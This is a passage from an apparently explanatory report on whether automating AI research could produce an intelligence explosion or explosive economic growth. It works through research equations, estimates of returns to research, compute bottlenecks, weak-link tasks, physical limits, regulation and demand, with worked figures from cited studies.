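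The model also indicates how early a government or company would have to act if it did not wait for proof. If each idea doubles efficiency and a response takes twelve months, the response has to begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95 percent chance of being ready in time. In the example, the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average, so even a response begun at the start would be too late to meet that standard. These figures illustrate the model and do not forecast AI progress, since nobody knows how much a typical idea improves efficiency or whether the exponent exceeds 1.

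The observer in this test chooses between only two curves. Without that restriction, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because Ord's test depends on growth at every level of capability. Even a process that has grown exponentially so far may later accelerate fast enough to reach infinity in finite time.

Measurement error makes the problem worse. The future looks very different if a 1 percent gain in capability raises the speed of progress by 1.02 percent rather than 0.98 percent, and no current measure of AI capability is precise enough to distinguish the two. Ord therefore suggests also looking at how this percentage has been changing, and at how quickly and how far developers can shorten the time from one AI system to the next.

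## Judging whether automated AI research would accelerate itself

Capability scores cannot yet show whether AI progress will keep accelerating, so economists also study the mechanism that could sustain the acceleration. If AI systems do AI research, better systems can build better successors. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". But this kind of feedback loop doesn't guarantee an explosion. Engineers have long used better chips to run better chip-design tools without causing runaway growth in computing power. Progress accelerates only if each round of it adds research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find.

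"Intelligence explosion", like "explosive growth", can refer to either the rate of growth or the shape of its curve. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in the first sense, for an acceleration that fits years of advances into months or less. Its 22 authors include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues use it in the second sense, for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. They first ask whether acceleration would sustain itself, which is a weaker condition than an explosion in their sense.

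### The research equation

Economists who study innovation often assume that

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the quality of AI software, for example its algorithmic efficiency, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress speeds up as labour increases. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed by 2^λ, so if λ is 0.5, progress is only 1.41 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.

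The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

L^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides A's growth rate by 2^β. If β is 1, the team adds the same amount to A every year, so its percentage gains shrink as A grows.

While people do the research, software quality can grow at a constant rate only if the number of researchers keeps rising. L^λ then has to grow as fast as A^β, so each doubling of the research workforce brings λ/β doublings of software quality. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research.

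Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If A measures how efficiently the software runs, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. L is therefore proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. This is the growth equation with exponent p = 1 + λ − β, and growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. If r is 1.39, doubling the workforce brings 1.39 doublings of software quality, which add 1.39 doublings to the workforce. If r is 0.61, each doubling brings only 0.61 of another.

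### A case on each side of the threshold

The table below gives the total time in months for three values of λ, assuming β is fixed at 1.01 and the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months.

| Doublings of software quality | λ = 0.62, r = 0.61 | λ = 1.01, r = 1 | λ = 1.40, r = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 42 | 22.5 | 14 |
| 9 | 151 | 40.5 | 17 |

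At the lowest λ, each doubling takes 31 percent longer than the last, and software takes more than twelve years to become 512 times as good. At the highest λ, each doubling takes 24 percent less time than the last, and the same improvement takes less than a year and a half.

Progress can still be very fast for a while when r is below 1. Suppose λ is 0.62 and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. Progress immediately becomes 4.2 times as fast, then slows to its old pace over about 13 months. By then the software is 39 times as good, an improvement that would have taken two years at the old pace. People might well call this an explosion, even though the growth rate kept falling after the initial jump.

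### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from historical data on software quality and research effort. If both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if software efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers grows 2.2-fold, r is ln 3 / ln 2.2, or about 1.39.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did this for three subfields of AI research in 2025, counting the authors who had published papers in each. Chan and colleagues report that their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90 percent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which automated research would slow down. The central estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, as shown in the last column of the table.

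According to Cunningham and colleagues, two other studies find that progress in software and AI algorithms would not sustain an acceleration without feedback from AI to research. The studies are Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), a survey of ways to estimate how effort turns into ideas, and Eth and Davidson (2025), a report on a software intelligence explosion. Their finding implies that β is above zero, but it does not determine r, which also depends on λ.

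A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually set λ at 1 or below to allow for duplicated work. A likely reason is that compute grew along with the workforce. Some methods, such as the transformer design behind current language models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Ignoring this means crediting researchers with progress that depended on more chips. Chan and colleagues accept that r would then be lower if compute had stopped growing, which is the case the theory is meant to predict.

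Correcting other errors could raise r. Most estimates leave out gains made after the main training run, such as better ways for a model to use tools. Counting authors could bias the result in either direction, depending on whether the number of people left out grew faster or slower than the number counted.

The choice of what A measures may matter most. Existing estimates use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency, which is how much computation a finished model needs to do its work. Prices for running language models at a fixed level of performance have fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that, but inference efficiency may still be improving faster than training efficiency. Nobody has measured whether the two have the same returns to research.

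### From r to a date

With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the growth rate rises by 31 percent with each doubling of A, so it rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of how fast software alone has recently improved training efficiency. The nine doublings take about 17 months. After that, a year's progress at the original pace would take about five weeks.

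In Li and colleagues' example, the formula reaches infinity, the singularity, at 19 months, less than two months after the tenfold speed-up. Their other date, 16.65 months, assumes faster progress at the start and is close to 17 only by coincidence.

The timing is very sensitive to r. In the third subfield, where the whole interval for r lies above 1, the singularity is about eight years away at the lower end (1.07) and less than six months away at the upper end (3.21), with β held at 1.01. At the lower end, software would have to become about 200 trillion times as efficient before the growth rate rose tenfold, and progress would probably hit some ceiling first. At the average values, an improvement of about 370-fold is enough for the same rise.

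Chan and colleagues do not treat the infinity as a prediction, because some problems have to be solved one after another and hardware speed is limited. They add that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits. They also say that a tenfold speed-up within about 1.5 years requires r to stay at its estimated level and no other bottleneck to appear. In addition, economists have tested such equations mostly on growth of a few percent a year.

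The equation might have to apply to a research workforce far larger than today's. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (pieces of text) a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, the length of a researcher's working day. If expert-level AI systems need about as much computing power to run as current ones, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies now employ thousands. With λ at 1.40, a thousandfold increase in effort would make progress 16,000 times as fast, and a year's progress would take about half an hour. A training run alone can take three months, so the equation must fail well before progress becomes that fast.

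The calculation of 17 months leaves out this initial jump, which makes it cautious in one respect, and it also leaves out every bottleneck.

### Fifteen percent a point

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to count AI researchers by following a small improvement around the loop. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and multiply three elasticities:

- Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each grown about threefold a year, so 1 percent more effort brings about 1 percent more efficiency.
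- Across models, 1 percent more training compute goes with about 0.065 more points on the index. If better algorithms are as good as more compute, 1 percent more efficiency adds 0.065 points too.
- The last elasticity is how much one extra point raises research effort, for which there is almost no direct evidence.

For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must increase research effort by at least another 1 percent, or about 15 percent per point (1/0.065). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

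The actual figure seems to be lower, at about 9 percent a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. At that time studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. In 2026 Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. At 15 percent a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

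Even 9 percent per point is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, because it comes from the staff's own judgement. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. AI that speeds up people's work also does not supply the chips for their experiments. If labour is a third of research costs, roughly what Cottier and colleagues found for the cost of developing models, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort by about 59 percent, or 3 percent per point. The fourfold figure also comes from a report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it does not quite correspond to the sixteen points.

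An average over sixteen points can also hide a rising trend. Suppose the first eight points made staff 1.4 times as productive and the next eight raised this to four times. Each of the second eight would then raise productivity by 14 percent, almost enough to meet the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

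The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Published figures for the growth of algorithmic efficiency at the frontier range from 2.5× to 10× a year. If research effort is still growing threefold a year, the threshold would be 18 percent a point at the low end of that range and 7 percent at the high end. At 7 percent, the loop would already be strong enough on the staff's own figures. But if new coding agents have made research effort grow much faster than threefold, each unit of effort has brought less progress, and the threshold is above 15 percent.

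A second estimate, based on costs, suggests that the threshold is still some way off. Cunningham and colleagues use an older study of how far extra running time can replace extra training to infer that one more point on the index is equivalent to 15 to 30 percent more AI workers. A point raises total research effort by less than that, in proportion to the share of the research budget that pays for running AI systems. Even if a point is equivalent to 30 percent more workers, that share, which companies do not publish, would have to be about half to meet the threshold.

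Forecasts don't help much in choosing between these figures. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) gave 8 percent. Both groups answered before most of the growth in the use of coding agents.

### Adding loops together

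AI progress could feed back on itself through hardware as well as software. Better AI could help to design chips, and companies can spend the revenue from it on more hardware. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress in one sector raises the productivity of research in others.

Two sectors that would each slow down on their own can accelerate together. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software raises the speed of software progress by 0.7 percent, and the corresponding figure for hardware is 0.5 percent. Both figures are below 1, software by 0.3 and hardware by 0.5, so neither sector can sustain an acceleration alone. Together they accelerate if the product of their effects on each other exceeds the product of these shortfalls, which is 0.15. If a 1 percent improvement in either sector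 speeds up progress in the other by 0.3 percent, the product of the effects is 0.09 and growth still slows. At 0.4 percent, the product is 0.16 and both sectors accelerate. With more sectors, all these effects go in a table, and growth accelerates when the table's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of their combined strength, is above 1.

In a simple simulation fitted to AI trends, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, together with only 5 percent automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. The result holds even when some tasks slow down the rest, provided that automation advances fast enough. The date depends on the assumed returns to research and pace of automation, and the model assumes that the links between sectors remain stable far outside the range in which anyone has observed them.

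The loop through revenue may already be important to AI companies. On the staff's estimate of 9 percent per point, a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.56 percent through research. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the best score on the index has risen about 14 points a year, which works out to 8 percent more revenue per point. If better models caused all of that growth and compute spending followed revenue, a 1 percent increase in compute would lead to a further 0.51 percent increase. The effects of the two loops would then add up to slightly more than the threshold of 1.

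This sum overstates the strength of both loops. Revenue also grows because more firms learn about existing products, and investors rather than customers pay for most of the hardware. If every company bought chips at once, chip prices would rise. But the sum shows that a weak software loop does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration. This acceleration would be slower, because new chips and data centres take years to build, while software improvements can be used almost immediately.

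### Scarce compute for experiments

AI researchers learn mainly from experiments, which use chips. By one estimate, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. This need for chips casts doubt on the case for a fast software loop, which depends on more researchers producing more ideas with the same chips.

Suppose a company has enough compute to run 1,000 experiments a year, each a hundredth of the size of its largest training run. With a thousand times as many researchers, it could still run only 1,000 experiments. It could choose them better and learn more from each, but at some point extra researchers would only be waiting for compute. More efficient algorithms would not allow more experiments if each had to stay the same size relative to the largest run, because the efficiency gain would make both more powerful in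 the same proportion.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Whitfill and Wu also tried to use changes in the relative price of labour and experimental compute to estimate how well labour can replace that compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

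There are good reasons to doubt that experiments must keep the same relative size. Researchers already predict how large models will perform from much smaller ones, and a larger AI workforce could work on better predictions or on methods that need fewer experiments. But small experiments may miss what matters at frontier scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency had improved 2.5× a year at frontier scale but only 1.5× a year at small scale.

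Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is

min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A equals T. Beyond that point, an automated laboratory could make its algorithms a thousand times better and gain nothing until it had more chips. The reply is that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because compute was growing and those were the methods worth finding. If compute stopped growing, they would look for methods that do more with small runs, as academic groups with little hardware already do. This is plausible, but past data cannot confirm it, since compute has grown throughout the period they cover.

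Computation also takes time, no matter how many chips a company owns. A fixed delay between one AI system and the next would rule out a singularity, though it would still permit very fast growth. Developers can shorten the delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but it is unclear how much time this can save.

### Tasks that stay human

If AI systems can do only part of AI research, research effort no longer grows in proportion to software quality. One simple assumption is that total effort is a weighted geometric average of AI and human labour, with a weight f on the AI part. When A doubles, effort then rises by a factor of only 2^f, and the condition for acceleration becomes

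f × r > 1

AI systems would have to do at least 72 percent of the research if r is 1.39, and at least 83 percent if r is 1.2. If r is below 1, even full automation would not be enough. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that Claude completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. That figure is not a direct measure of f, because the remaining tasks may contribute more or less to progress than their share of the work.

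The geometric average assumes that plenty of one kind of labour can make up for a lack of the other. Where people have to finish their part before the rest can continue, even a small human share limits the speedup. If a project takes ten days and people must do one day of it, infinitely fast AI systems can make the project at most ten times as fast. To make it a hundred times as fast, the AI systems would also have to take over nine tenths of the work people do on that day.

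*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore divides AI progress into two kinds of gains. Efficiency gains increase the output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, while capability gains increase the share of tasks that AI can do. Capability gains can keep removing the bottleneck that limits efficiency gains. Davidson and colleagues' finding that bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity depends on this continued automation. There are almost no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much they would delay the others.

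The standard equation also counts AI researchers by the number of copies. This implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calls this implausible. If ability matters this much, a company gains less than the equation implies by running more copies of a mediocre system, and it would gain more by building a better one. Estimates of r that treat more copies and better systems as interchangeable could therefore be too high or too low, depending on which of the two AI research produces.

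### Returns that fall as progress continues

Research that passes the threshold for accelerating itself today may later fall below it, because any of the elasticities can change. Suppose that two parts of a training process each use half of the compute, and that AI systems can improve only one of them. Cutting that part's compute by 10 percent saves 5 percent of the total. Once that part needs only a hundredth of its original compute, another 10 percent cut saves only about 0.1 percent of what the whole process then uses. The whole process can never become more than twice as efficient. Other improvements also have limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

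One experiment found such a decline. Tom Cunningham and other METR researchers had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found savings cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human progress cost roughly $2,500 per 1 percent gain in speed and slowed much less quickly. The researchers compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take all the low fruit.

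The result comes from a single run of the agents on one task, and it concerns spending more on the same AI system. Returns to running one system fall as it exhausts the easy ideas, but a more capable successor could find harder ones, so a forecast has to account for both. Nobody knows whether returns will fall faster than new systems improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which the condition for acceleration holds for a while and then fails until AI systems learn to help with the next bottleneck.

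### Gains that do not transfer

AI systems could also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Software that makes training faster is easy to test, since an agent can run it and time it. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on research optimisation problems, but have low success rates on complex debugging problems. Skill at optimisation may be enough for AI research to keep accelerating itself if many improvements to AI software come from it.

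They therefore separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities appear in the condition for algorithms to accelerate. Broad abilities also depend on other things, especially data. In mathematics and programming, a model can generate attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. In biology, it may have to wait for slow and expensive laboratory results, so algorithms could accelerate while progress in biology hardly changed.

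Some gains from a narrow loop would probably spread to other fields. An agent trying only to raise benchmark scores might discover a method for learning from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field. But the research equation does not imply that this would happen, and accelerating improvement in training efficiency would not be evidence that it had.

Company reports do not yet show whether even the narrow loop is accelerating. OpenAI measured 3.1 days of agent running time for each human working day by mid-August 2026. Li and colleagues point out that this figure does not estimate effective research labour or r, since an agent can run all day and contribute little. To estimate the strength of the loop, outsiders would need to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how the companies divide research budgets among people, experiments and running AI systems,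 and how many technical advances the AI systems produce.

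## Judging whether compute growth can become explosive output growth

AI could speed up AI research for years without much effect on the world economy. Training compute already grows about fivefold a year, yet the International Monetary Fund expects world output to grow 3.1 percent in 2026. The whole economy could grow at anything like the rate of compute only if people spent far more of their income on what AI produces, or if AI systems replaced workers almost everywhere.

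### What a fast-growing sector adds

A sector's contribution to total growth is roughly its share of spending multiplied by its real growth rate. Compute is one input to a small industry, so a fivefold increase in compute does not make GDP grow fivefold.

Suppose a sector produces 0.1 percent of output and triples every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent. In the first year it raises total growth by about 0.2 percentage points, to 3.2 percent. If relative prices stay fixed and the sector keeps tripling, it makes up 2.4 percent of the economy after three years, and total growth is nearly 8 percent. Total growth reaches 30 percent after just under five years, when the sector makes up 13.7 percent of the economy.

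That result holds only if nothing slows the sector down. If its growth rate halves every year, from 200 percent to 100, then 50 and so on, the sector levels off at about 14 times its original size and never adds as much as 0.3 percentage points to economic growth. Falling prices can also limit its contribution. If customers spend a constant 0.1 percent of their income on the sector while its output triples every year, its relative price falls by about two thirds a year and its contribution to growth stays at 0.2 percentage points.

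Computing has behaved more like the case with falling prices. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, which is growth of about 45 percent a year for half a century. But income per person in the United States kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Prices fell so fast that information technology's share of value added stayed small, at about 3 to 4.5 percent since 1985 in a chart from Jones's slides.

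At market exchange rates, 0.1 percent of world output is about $120 billion a year. An AI company's revenue is a poor measure of its share of world output, because output includes only value added, which is revenue minus what the company pays others for inputs. Anthropic's computing bill was running at nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue that just covered that bill would equal 0.03 percent of world output, but most of the value would be added by the companies that make the chips, run the data centres and generate the power. Adding up the revenue of AI developers, cloud providers and chip makers would count many of the same dollars two or three times.

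Investment currently has a more visible effect on output. Capital spending by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon was about 0.34 percent of world output in 2025, and the 77 percent rise they planned for 2026 would add at most about 0.26 points to world growth. The actual contribution is lower, because some of the increase reflects higher prices and some of the money would otherwise have gone to other investment. The added spending also counts as growth whether or not the new data centres make anyone more productive.

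### The argument from AI labour

The case for explosive growth does not rely on AI remaining a separate sector that gets bigger and bigger. Davidson's 2021 report and the 2023 review by Erdil and Besiroglu argue instead that AI could change how the whole economy grows. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI systems can do nearly all the work that people do. An economy can then add workers by building chips and robots, just as it adds machines today.
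2. Doubling every physical input, including AI workers, roughly doubles output, because companies can copy factories and offices that already exist.
3. A larger economy also does more research, and everyone can use a new idea at once.

If all three hold, doubling the inputs more than doubles output and growth accelerates, as it did when more output led to more people.

In symbols, output is

Y = A × K^d

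where A is the level of technology and K includes both machines and AI workers. The exponent d is 1 if copying everything doubles output, and lower if some input is scarce. Ideas get harder to find, and Erdil and Besiroglu take from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues an estimate that each doubling of research effort eventually brings 0.32 doublings of technology in the US economy. Growth then accelerates if

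d + 0.32 > 1

or whenever d is above 0.68. With d equal to 1, doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2^1.32, or 2.5.

The economy-wide counterpart of r, the returns to research, is 0.32, far below the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for AI software. With r this low, a research loop alone would slow down, but economic growth can still accelerate because the extra output is invested in machines and AI workers as well as research.

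Computing capacity limits the number of AI workers, so its growth matters to this argument. By one estimate, a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At their peak speed, the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 could match about 40 million brains, roughly 1 percent of the world's workforce. If the stock kept growing 2.6× a year, it would match the whole workforce in less than five years, or in about seven if a brain performs ten times as many operations. Nobody has software that uses chips as well as a brain uses its neurons, and many of the chips would be used to train models. But if developers did write such software, a large AI workforce could appear quickly.

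### Fast growth without acceleration

Growth could exceed 30 percent a year even if research contributed nothing. Erdil and Besiroglu also examine an economy with fixed technology, in which investment pays for machines and for AI workers that cost c dollars each. If the economy saves a share s of its output, growth before depreciation is approximately

0.3 × s × (150,000 / c)^0.7

Combining 2023 chip prices with the estimate of 10^15 operations a second gives a value for c of about $15,000. Growth is then 30 percent if the economy saves a fifth of its output.

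This growth would be explosive by rate but not by shape, because the rate stays constant as the economy grows. In an older model, Hanson found a similar jump in growth, from 4.3 percent a year to roughly the rate at which computers improve, which he put at 40 percent a year.

The growth rate depends heavily on what AI workers cost. If matching a brain takes 10^16 operations a second, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth is only 6 percent before depreciation. Industrial robots cost about $100,000 each in 2015, and adding one to every $15,000 AI worker would cut growth from 30 percent to about 7 percent. But a tenfold fall in the cost of AI workers would make growth five times as fast, and chips have been getting cheaper quickly.

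Depreciation matters just as much. If chips and machines lost 30 percent of their value each year, an economy that saved a quarter of its output and paid $15,000 per AI worker would grow by less than 8 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that saving 40 percent would restore growth to 30 percent, and that some East Asian countries have saved that much, though the world as a whole invests only about a quarter.

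Adding workers also does not automatically make people richer. Doubling both the population and the number of machines would double output but leave output per person the same. AI workers would have to produce more for the existing population without better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that most people could consume far more without new inventions, since raising everyone to the living standards of a country's richest residents would multiply its output many times.

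### The tasks that machines cannot do

The premise that AI can do nearly all work is the hardest to defend. As in AI research, the tasks that still need people may limit output however cheap everything else becomes. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls these tasks "weak links". The idea is related to Kremer's "O-ring" theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

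The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose AI makes the tasks that account for a share s of spending completely free and unlimited, while output of all the other tasks stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

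| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of spending | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all labour, 33% of spending | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of spending | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3 for σ. At that value, unlimited free software would make the economy only about 1 percent larger. Free cognitive work, which they take to be half of all labour, would make it less than 20 percent larger. Even if 95 percent of the economy became free over twenty years, that would add only about 6.6 percent a year to growth.

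This calculation assumes that displaced workers stay idle, but a lawyer whose work AI now does can move to a job that still needs people. In their own version, Erdil and Besiroglu let all the freed inputs move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies the gain by another 1/(1 − s). With σ at 0.3, free cognitive work then raises output by nearly 80 percent instead of 19 percent. Making 95 percent of the economy free multiplies output by 72 instead of 3.6. A 72-fold increase over twenty years is growth of 24 percent a year.

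The true value probably lies between these figures. Former lawyers can learn to care for elderly patients, but they cannot replace land or machinery, and retraining takes years. Still, whether workers can change occupations affects the result more than most disputed details of AI progress.

The value of σ is also disputed. Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from studies of how easily American companies substitute machines for workers. That range probably overstates σ, because those studies partly measure companies automating more tasks, not customers switching between tasks. A σ of 0.3 is low, though, and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5.

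Economic history seems to support the weak-links view. In their debate, Clancy and Besiroglu discuss a model in which machines take over 1 percent of research tasks each year, while the remaining tasks need 1 percent more work because ideas get harder to find. The two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2 percent. Clancy argues that this happened in the twentieth century, when machines took over the work of dockers, assembly workers and human "computers" without speeding up growth. Growth would become explosive only if automation proceeded much faster or covered every task.

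Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required expensive changes to everything around them, while an AI system that could do whatever a person does could take over many jobs at once. He also argues that tasks that are hard to automate attract investment because they become so valuable. If people eventually automate the last of these tasks, growth could surge as the cheap output from other tasks becomes useful.

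Jones and Tonetti agree about the end but expect it to take much longer to arrive. They fitted a model of automation to US data since 1950 and simulated two futures:

- If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be at a constant growth rate.
- If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

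In slides presented in May 2026, Jones put growth in the faster future at 13 percent in 2040. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes.

The historical estimates behind these simulations are less reliable than their precision suggests. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks companies had automated in each period. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT reported, this minimum falls to 0.1 points. The simulations also use past research and investment to project how AI would spread, and someone who expects a break with the past would dispute that approach.

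### Building machines, power plants and cities

An economy that grows 30 percent a year needs roughly 30 percent more physical inputs each year, unless it uses them more efficiently. China's economy grew about 10 percent a year for decades, and Erdil and Besiroglu note that economies have also grown about 15 percent in a single year. They argue that doubling the higher rate is not such a large step if AI can help plan and build factories. In their model, delays of a few years between investment and production would lower growth only slightly, provided that the world can expand its capital by 30 percent a year. But this condition comes close to assuming the answer, because the objection is that nobody can build that fast.

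Absolute limits on energy and land are further away. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If energy use and built-up land grew as fast as output, 30 percent annual growth would use up the land in about 16 years and the energy in about 26.

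These limits could end explosive growth but would not prevent it from starting. Bottlenecks in grids, mines and chip factories are more likely to prevent it, because demand for their output would have to double every 2.6 years unless efficiency improved greatly. Erdil and Besiroglu also try to estimate the odds of an unforeseen bottleneck from history. After the invention of farming, the growth rate rose about 30-fold before slow population growth stopped the acceleration. Applying a simple statistical rule to that one case gives a 40 percent chance of another bottleneck before growth becomes ten times faster. They think the true risk is substantially lower, but one historical case cannot settle the question.

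### Slow adoption and regulation

Even complete automation would not cause explosive growth if it happened slowly enough. A ten-thousandfold increase in output averages 30 percent a year if it takes 35 years, and only 12 percent if it takes 80. Rinehart gives reasons to expect delays. Farmers in the American Wheat Belt began using tractors in the 1920s, but tractors took another twenty years to spread widely in the Corn Belt. Automatic equipment took nearly a century to replace hand-operated telephone switchboards. Companies would also need permits for data centres, new production methods and new habits.

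Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that the gap between AI's first clear effect on growth and full automation could last more than 30 or 40 years, because falling computing costs would close it. Their argument may be right about the technology, but it applies less to customers and managers. In the example, a 40-year delay would also keep average growth below 30 percent, although growth could pass that rate towards the end.

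Governments could also restrict large training runs, require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or stop developers from using some kinds of data. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules would work more like nuclear arms control than like the regulation of nuclear power, because AI offers countries large economic and military advantages. They cite the precedent of England, which banned machine exports and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its industrial machinery from foreign rivals. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Parliament eventually gave up the bans.

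The English bans tried to stop a technology from spreading abroad, while most rules on AI would limit its use at home. Requiring a doctor to sign every prescription is much easier to enforce than searching every ship. If such rules kept a quarter of tasks in human hands and σ were one third, fully automating the rest would multiply output by at most eight, even if all the freed inputs moved to the remaining tasks. Over twenty years, that is growth of 11 percent a year, so regulation could prevent explosive growth without stopping AI development.

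### Whether people would want so much

Production also has to be valuable to someone. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of a pizzeria that gets more efficient as it grows. Eventually its customers have had enough pizza and want hamburgers, and better ways to make pizza may not help with hamburgers. Rich people also have only 24 hours a day, so someone with a hundred cars cannot enjoy each one as much as someone with one.

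The pizza example is a good reason to expect spending to shift towards whatever remains scarce, which is already part of the weak-links argument. It is a weaker reason to expect total demand to run out. Most people are far from having everything they want, and GDP also counts spending on medical research, power plants and spacecraft. Demand could still fall short if nearly all income went to a few owners who had no use for more goods or more factories. How governments and companies shared the income would then affect how fast output grew.

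### How delicate the models are

The Foundation for American Innovation also objects that explosive growth follows almost automatically from the choice of exponent. With fixed technology, growth is constant only if d is exactly 1, and economists usually treat such a model as a toy. The foundation adds that the figure of 0.32 for returns to research may not hold in an economy with vastly more researchers, and that rising returns in one company or city may disappear in the economy as a whole.

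Erdil and Besiroglu answer that growth in their full model accelerates whenever d is above 0.68, so d does not have to be exactly 1. This threshold depends on the figure of 0.32 for returns to research, and the essay is right that nobody has tested that figure far outside past experience. If returns to research fell to zero, d would again have to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate.

But missing the knife edge affects the shape of growth much more than its rate. Suppose research adds nothing, d is 0.9 and growth starts at 30 percent a year. The growth rate falls as K^−0.1, so it halves only after capital has grown about a thousandfold. Growth would always be slowing and would never reach infinity, but it would still transform the world within a few decades.

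Jones and Tonetti's model is delicate too. They summarise the strength of all its feedback in a number Φ. If Φ is below 1, long-run growth in income per person is

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

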